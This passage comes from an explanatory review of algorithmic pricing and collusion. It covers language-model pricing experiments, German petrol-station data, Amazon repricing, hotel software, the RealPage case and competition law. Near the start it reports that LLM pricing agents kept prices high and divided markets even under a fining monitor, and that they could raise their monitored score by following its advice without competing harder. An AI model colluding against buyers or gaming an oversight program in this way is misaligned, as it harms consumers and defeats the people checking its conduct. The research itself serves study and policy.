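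Under the third set of rules, a program looked for signs of market division and fined firms between 35 and 100 percent of a round's profit. It intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, so the prospect of fines rarely deterred firms completely. Its notices also advised firms to spread production over both products. Much of the score measures that spread, so agents could improve their score by following the advice without competing harder in other ways. Total profit fell by 16 percent, though the fines themselves may account for part of the drop.

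Without any rules, the mixed pairs in this experiment averaged 3.22 and the same-model pairs 2.98. Like Lee's results, these averages give no reason to expect that buying from different suppliers will by itself prevent collusion.

### Which differences matter, and for how long

An agent's goal and what it can see of its rivals seem to matter more than whether its rivals use the same model. Changing either one lowered prices with both models that Keppo and colleagues tried, though with GPT-5 mini not by enough to help buyers much. The maker of the model also matters a great deal, because some models hold high prices and others do not. But knowing only that two sellers use models from different makers does little to predict the price they will reach. There is too little evidence to rank the effect of using different types of algorithm.

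The result can depend on how long the experiment runs. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, four identical sellers took 542 periods on average to settle, so a 200-period run would have ended before most of them had finished adjusting. Lee's markets usually settled much sooner, if they settled at all, and in a 300-period pilot of the one-model markets, the later periods gave almost the same results. At one price an hour, though, 200 periods is a little over eight days. Costs, demand and competitors stayed the same throughout, so none of these experiments shows how agents would respond if they changed.

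Rankings of specific models are even less reliable. Lee collected the runs in two batches on consecutive days. In the market shared by Gemini and GPT, Δ averaged 0.05 in the first batch and 0.65 in the second. Each batch had ten runs, so chance could explain the gap, but Lee also cannot rule out that a company changed its model overnight.

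## What prices in real markets show

The experiments described so far took place in laboratories or simulations, where researchers chose the costs, the demand and usually the algorithms. A few studies use prices that real firms charged. They give good evidence that pricing software changes prices and sometimes raises them, but much weaker evidence that independent programs learned on their own to raise prices.

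### Why real prices are hard to interpret

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes three obstacles to measuring how pricing software affects competition. Firms rarely reveal when they started using the software. The firms that adopt it are also not a random sample. A well-run petrol station may both buy software sooner and earn higher margins, so a simple comparison would attribute the effect of good management to the software. And even if the software does raise margins, it may do so by helping firms charge different customers different prices, which doesn't require weaker competition.

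It is also hard to find out what the software does. In *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) surveyed 185 repricing tools from 130 suppliers, relying on the suppliers' own descriptions because they could not inspect the code. Suppliers claimed to use AI in 55 percent of the tools but described only 27 percent as self-learning, and some of those claims may be exaggerated. Many tools follow rules that the seller picks from a menu, such as staying €5 above the cheapest competitor. "Algorithmic pricing" in field data therefore often involves no learning. The survey leaves out programs that firms build for themselves.

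Simple pricing rules can accidentally push prices very high. Brown and MacKay mention two Amazon sellers of the same book about flies. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other at 1.270589 times the first one's. Each round of repricing raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), by Assad, Clark and colleagues, is the field study closest to the simulations. Clark and Ershov summarise it in an article of the same name. Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. The unit sends the prices to apps and navigation systems so that drivers can find cheap fuel, but stations can use the same data to watch their rivals. The study covers every station in the country from January 2016 to December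 2018. According to trade publications, AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017.

No list of adopters exists, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices:

1. For each station, they measured how often it changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather.
2. For each of these four measures, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly.
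3. They counted a station as an adopter if the weeks for at least two measures fell within four weeks of each other.

About 20 percent of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

Stations that adopt the software are not a random sample, so the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand. A brand's headquarters may subsidise software or train station managers to use it. A station is more likely to adopt if many of its brand's other stations have, for reasons that have little to do with its own manager or neighbourhood. The researchers estimated the effect of adoption using only the variation explained by the brand's other stations, a technique economists call instrumental variables.

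On this basis, adoption raised a station's margin by about 15 percent on average, but the effect differed greatly between markets. An earlier version of the study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021), found no significant change in margins at stations with no competitor in their postcode. If the software raised margins only by forecasting costs or demand better, these stations should have gained as well.

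The most informative comparison is between areas with exactly two stations. When only one station adopted, average margins did not change. When both adopted, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38 percent, and prices rose by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank. The published study also includes areas with three stations, where margins again rose only when all three adopted.

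The estimates changed as the researchers revised their method:

| | January 2021 version | Version accepted for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Measures used to detect adoption | 3 | 4 |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average rise in an adopter's margin | About 9% | About 15% |
| Rise where all local stations adopted | About 38% (two stations) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

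The Marketing Science Institute (2024), describing a talk by Ershov, gives 30 percent for the last row. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but the main pattern remained after a change that removed about a third of the supposed adopters.

### Did the petrol software learn to collude?

The strongest sign of learning is that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software, as Assad and colleagues report in the 2021 version of their paper. Better forecasts should have raised margins sooner, whereas learning algorithms may need a long time to settle on a strategy. However, a typical Q-learner setting one price an hour would need 97 years. Suppliers say that their programs first train on past data, which might shorten the process. The delay could also have a human cause, such as managers gradually trusting the software with more decisions.

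Where both stations had adopted pricing algorithms, each also became more likely to respond to the other's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but no more likely to respond to an increase. The more expensive station became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The researchers conclude that the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable, because the rival always follows.

Part of this pattern may come from the method, because researchers identified adopters partly by changes in how fast they responded to rivals, but that doesn't explain why stations responded differently to price cuts and increases. A station that matches price cuts may just be protecting its sales, though, and researchers cannot force a real station to cut its price and then calculate whether the cut is profitable. Brown and MacKay point out that the result could come from collusion or from both stations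 committing to automatic rules that follow each other's prices, and the second explanation requires no learning.

There are other reasons for caution about the result:

- A station that changed its pricing for some other reason could look like an adopter. If both stations in an area changed at about the same time, something local may have affected both of them.
- A brand that pays for software may also change its discounts or pricing policy, which would undermine the use of brands as an instrument. The researchers got similar but somewhat larger estimates when they used local broadband quality instead, and a brand's policies should have little effect on that.
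- Most adoption dates from mid-2017 and the data end in December 2018. If margins took a year to rise, the study observes only about six months of higher margins in a typical area.
- Competing stations may have used the same supplier. Harrington (2024) notes that stations across Germany widely adopted software from one company, a2i Systems, and the study could not observe which program each station used.

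If one program set prices for both stations using data from both, it could coordinate them directly, which would not be independent learning. Assad and colleagues provide good evidence that competition weakened when all the stations in an area adopted pricing software, but not that separate programs learned to punish each other.

### Amazon sellers that undercut and reset

On Amazon, several sellers often offer the same product. The site usually gives one of them the "Buy Box", the panel with the button that most customers click. Calzolari and Hanspach cite an estimate that more than 80 percent of Amazon transactions involve the Buy Box. A low price is one of the main ways to win it, so many sellers use software that keeps their price just below a rival's.

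In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff found that sellers that started using a repricing tool lowered their prices by about 17 percent, and that market prices fell by almost 10 percent. Automation thus at first made competition fiercer. But a seller might start using such a tool just when it plans to compete harder, so the software may not have caused the whole drop.

Companies that sell repricing tools then tried to end these price wars by adding "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow. Suppose two sellers can profit on an item at prices as low as $12, and each keeps undercutting the other by 10 cents. The price would soon fall to about $12. But if one seller goes back up to $20 whenever its next cut would take it below $15, its rival, still programmed to undercut by 10 cents, follows it up to $19.90.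 The price then falls slowly to $15 and jumps again, so it averages about $17.50, even though both sellers spend nearly all their time undercutting.

Musolff found that the strategy works. When a seller adopted it in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. If both average effects applied to the same product, a 9.67 percent fall followed by an 11.4 percent rise would leave its market price almost unchanged. Prices could rise further, because in the model that best fits the data, the average price over a cycle equals the monopoly price. But these price cycles were still relatively rare, even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

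Klein's Q-learners fell into similar cycles when they had many prices to choose from. On Amazon, however, people worked out the strategy and wrote it into the software as a fixed rule. The rule also works without punishment, because the rival's program automatically follows the price up.

Other marketplaces may be similar. Calzolari and Hanspach cite a study suggesting that more than half of the sellers on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium, might use pricing algorithms. They add that simple rules can generate the price patterns observed there.

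### Retailers that reprice at different speeds

Brown and MacKay built their model of fast and slow sellers to explain a pattern in real prices. They recorded hourly prices for allergy medicines at the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one did so once a day, and two did so once a week, early on Sunday morning. In their Brookings article, *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*, they name Amazon and Walmart.com among the retailers they studied.

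For the same products, the retailer that repriced daily charged 10 percent more than the fastest one, and the two that repriced weekly charged about 30 percent more. The fastest retailers also responded quickly to slower ones' price changes, which suggests that their programs followed rules set in advance. Both findings fit the model, in which the faster seller undercuts a slower one that cannot respond in time.

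A price gap between retailers does not show that prices are higher overall. The slower retailers might have higher costs, or customers who compare prices less often. To estimate the overall effect, Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the retailers' prices and market shares and calculated what would happen if all five set prices at the same moment. By this calculation, the existing differences in technology raise average prices by 5 percent and profits by 10 percent. The accuracy of these figures depends on the model, because the researchers did not observe the same retailers competing at equal speeds.

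### Hotels where managers make the final decision

Some pricing software only recommends prices. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2026), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels whose managers received recommendations from an outside company. They had data on millions of recommendations, the prices managers then set, and the resulting bookings.

Managers changed the price for a given room type and arrival date about once a month, while the software changed its recommendation four times as often. When managers did change a price, they usually copied the recommendation. When they chose their own price instead, a recommended change of 10 percent led to an actual change of only about 7 percent.

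Garcia and colleagues explain this with a model in which changing a price takes the manager time and attention. The software company wants prices to change more often, so it has a reason to exaggerate its recommendations. They estimate that it overstates its information by about 20 percent, so if that information supported a rise of €10, the software would recommend a rise of €12. Managers expect this and discount the advice when they set a price themselves.

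The study does not examine how the hotels' rivals responded, so it is not evidence for or against collusion. It shows why software that sets prices itself may behave differently from software that advises people. In the simulations, a program usually punished a price cut in the very next period. A hotel that changes a price once a month could not retaliate nearly as fast. But hotels have a commercial reason to remove this delay. Garcia and colleagues estimate that letting the software set prices would reduce losses from badly chosen prices by 4 to 36 percent, compared with 1 to 2 percent under the existing arrangement. They estimate that about 80 percent of the improvement would come from changing prices more often.

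None of these studies tests a pricing agent built on a language model. The German data end in 2018, years before firms could buy such agents. Language models reached high prices in experiments, but whether they would do so with real customers, costs and competitors still needs to be tested.

### Rental software and shared data

US rental housing, which critics of pricing algorithms often cite, is a different kind of case. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that gives landlords daily rent recommendations (Fortune, 2025). In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and eight states sued the company, alleging, according to Williams, that its algorithms helped landlords fix prices. The lawsuit concerned software that used private data from competing landlords to recommend rents.

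Two landlords who take advice from one program with access to both landlords' private data are not independent learners. The program does not have to learn a rival's responses by trial and error, because the rival may also be its customer. Ye repeats an estimate that algorithmic pricing adds $3.8 billion a year to US rents. Even if that figure is right, it is not evidence about whether separate programs learn to collude.

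Economists also disagree about the effects of sharing such data. Managerial Econ's *Algorithmic Pricing Paper by some middling economist* (2026) summarises a paper in which Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol argue that it can strengthen competition. They argue that landlords who know how full their rivals' buildings are compete based on actual conditions instead of the average, and that firms gain less from colluding when occupancy is high because a nearly full building has little room for a rival's customers. This argument concerns incentives and does not measure what happened to rents.

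RealPage and the Department of Justice announced a settlement in November 2025, under which RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement bars RealPage's software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents (US Department of Justice, *Competitive Impact Statement*, 2025). RealPage also may not train its models on data from active leases (MLex, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, 2026). ProPublica reported that the company agreed to stop surveying the market for private information as well. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). In July, the Department of Justice filed a proposed judgment against Willow Bridge, one of the landlords (US Department of Justice, 2026).

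These terms cover private information that competitors share, so a program that learned only from public rents and its own landlord's results would not break them.

### What competition law reaches

In the United States, a price-fixing case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires proof of an agreement between separate firms. This rule easily covers firms that agree to fix prices and then use software to do it. Fisher (2025) gives the example of David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon and pleaded guilty to agreeing on prices with competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement.

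Article 101 of the EU treaty covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. In the Eturas case, which Calzolari and Hanspach describe, the operator of an online booking system messaged travel agents that it was capping their discounts at 3 percent. The Lithuanian competition authority fined both the operator and the agents. The message was important evidence because it could show that the agents knew about the cap.

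If two firms separately buy pricing programs, and the programs learn to keep prices high, investigators may find no promise or message between the firms. Clark and Ershov conclude that adopting such software independently would not break competition law in most jurisdictions.

Plaintiffs can struggle to prove an agreement even when competitors use the same software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Perils of Algorithmic Pricing* reports that US judges dismissed several lawsuits over hotel pricing software. The defendants had argued that the plaintiffs had not shown an agreement to collude and that hotels were free to ignore the recommended prices. Las Vegas resorts also won on appeal in August 2025, in a case that the Cato Institute (2026) discusses alongside the RealPage case.

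In 2025, California passed a law restricting "common pricing algorithms", which two or more firms use and which draw on competitors' data. New York banned certain software that coordinates rents among landlords. Both laws mainly target software that competitors share, so they make it easier to act in cases like RealPage's but do much less about two firms whose separate programs learn from public prices.

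Experts disagree about whether the law should go further. Fisher argues that research on algorithmic collusion is a reason to reconsider the requirement to prove an agreement. Den Boer and colleagues see no reason yet for authorities to be especially suspicious of pricing algorithms, except where firms use them to run a cartel or program them to collude. Germany's Monopolies Commission took a middle position in 2018. It called for more monitoring and said that, if evidence of harm emerged, the law could require firms already accused of anticompetitive conduct to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to it.

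The German petrol study strengthens the case for investigation, but it is a poor basis for a new prohibition because the cause of the higher margins is still unclear. A ban on sharing data would help if one supplier coordinated the stations, but not if separate programs had learned to punish price cuts. As a practical first step, Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of the software petrol stations use. That would at least show whether neighbouring stations were running the same program.
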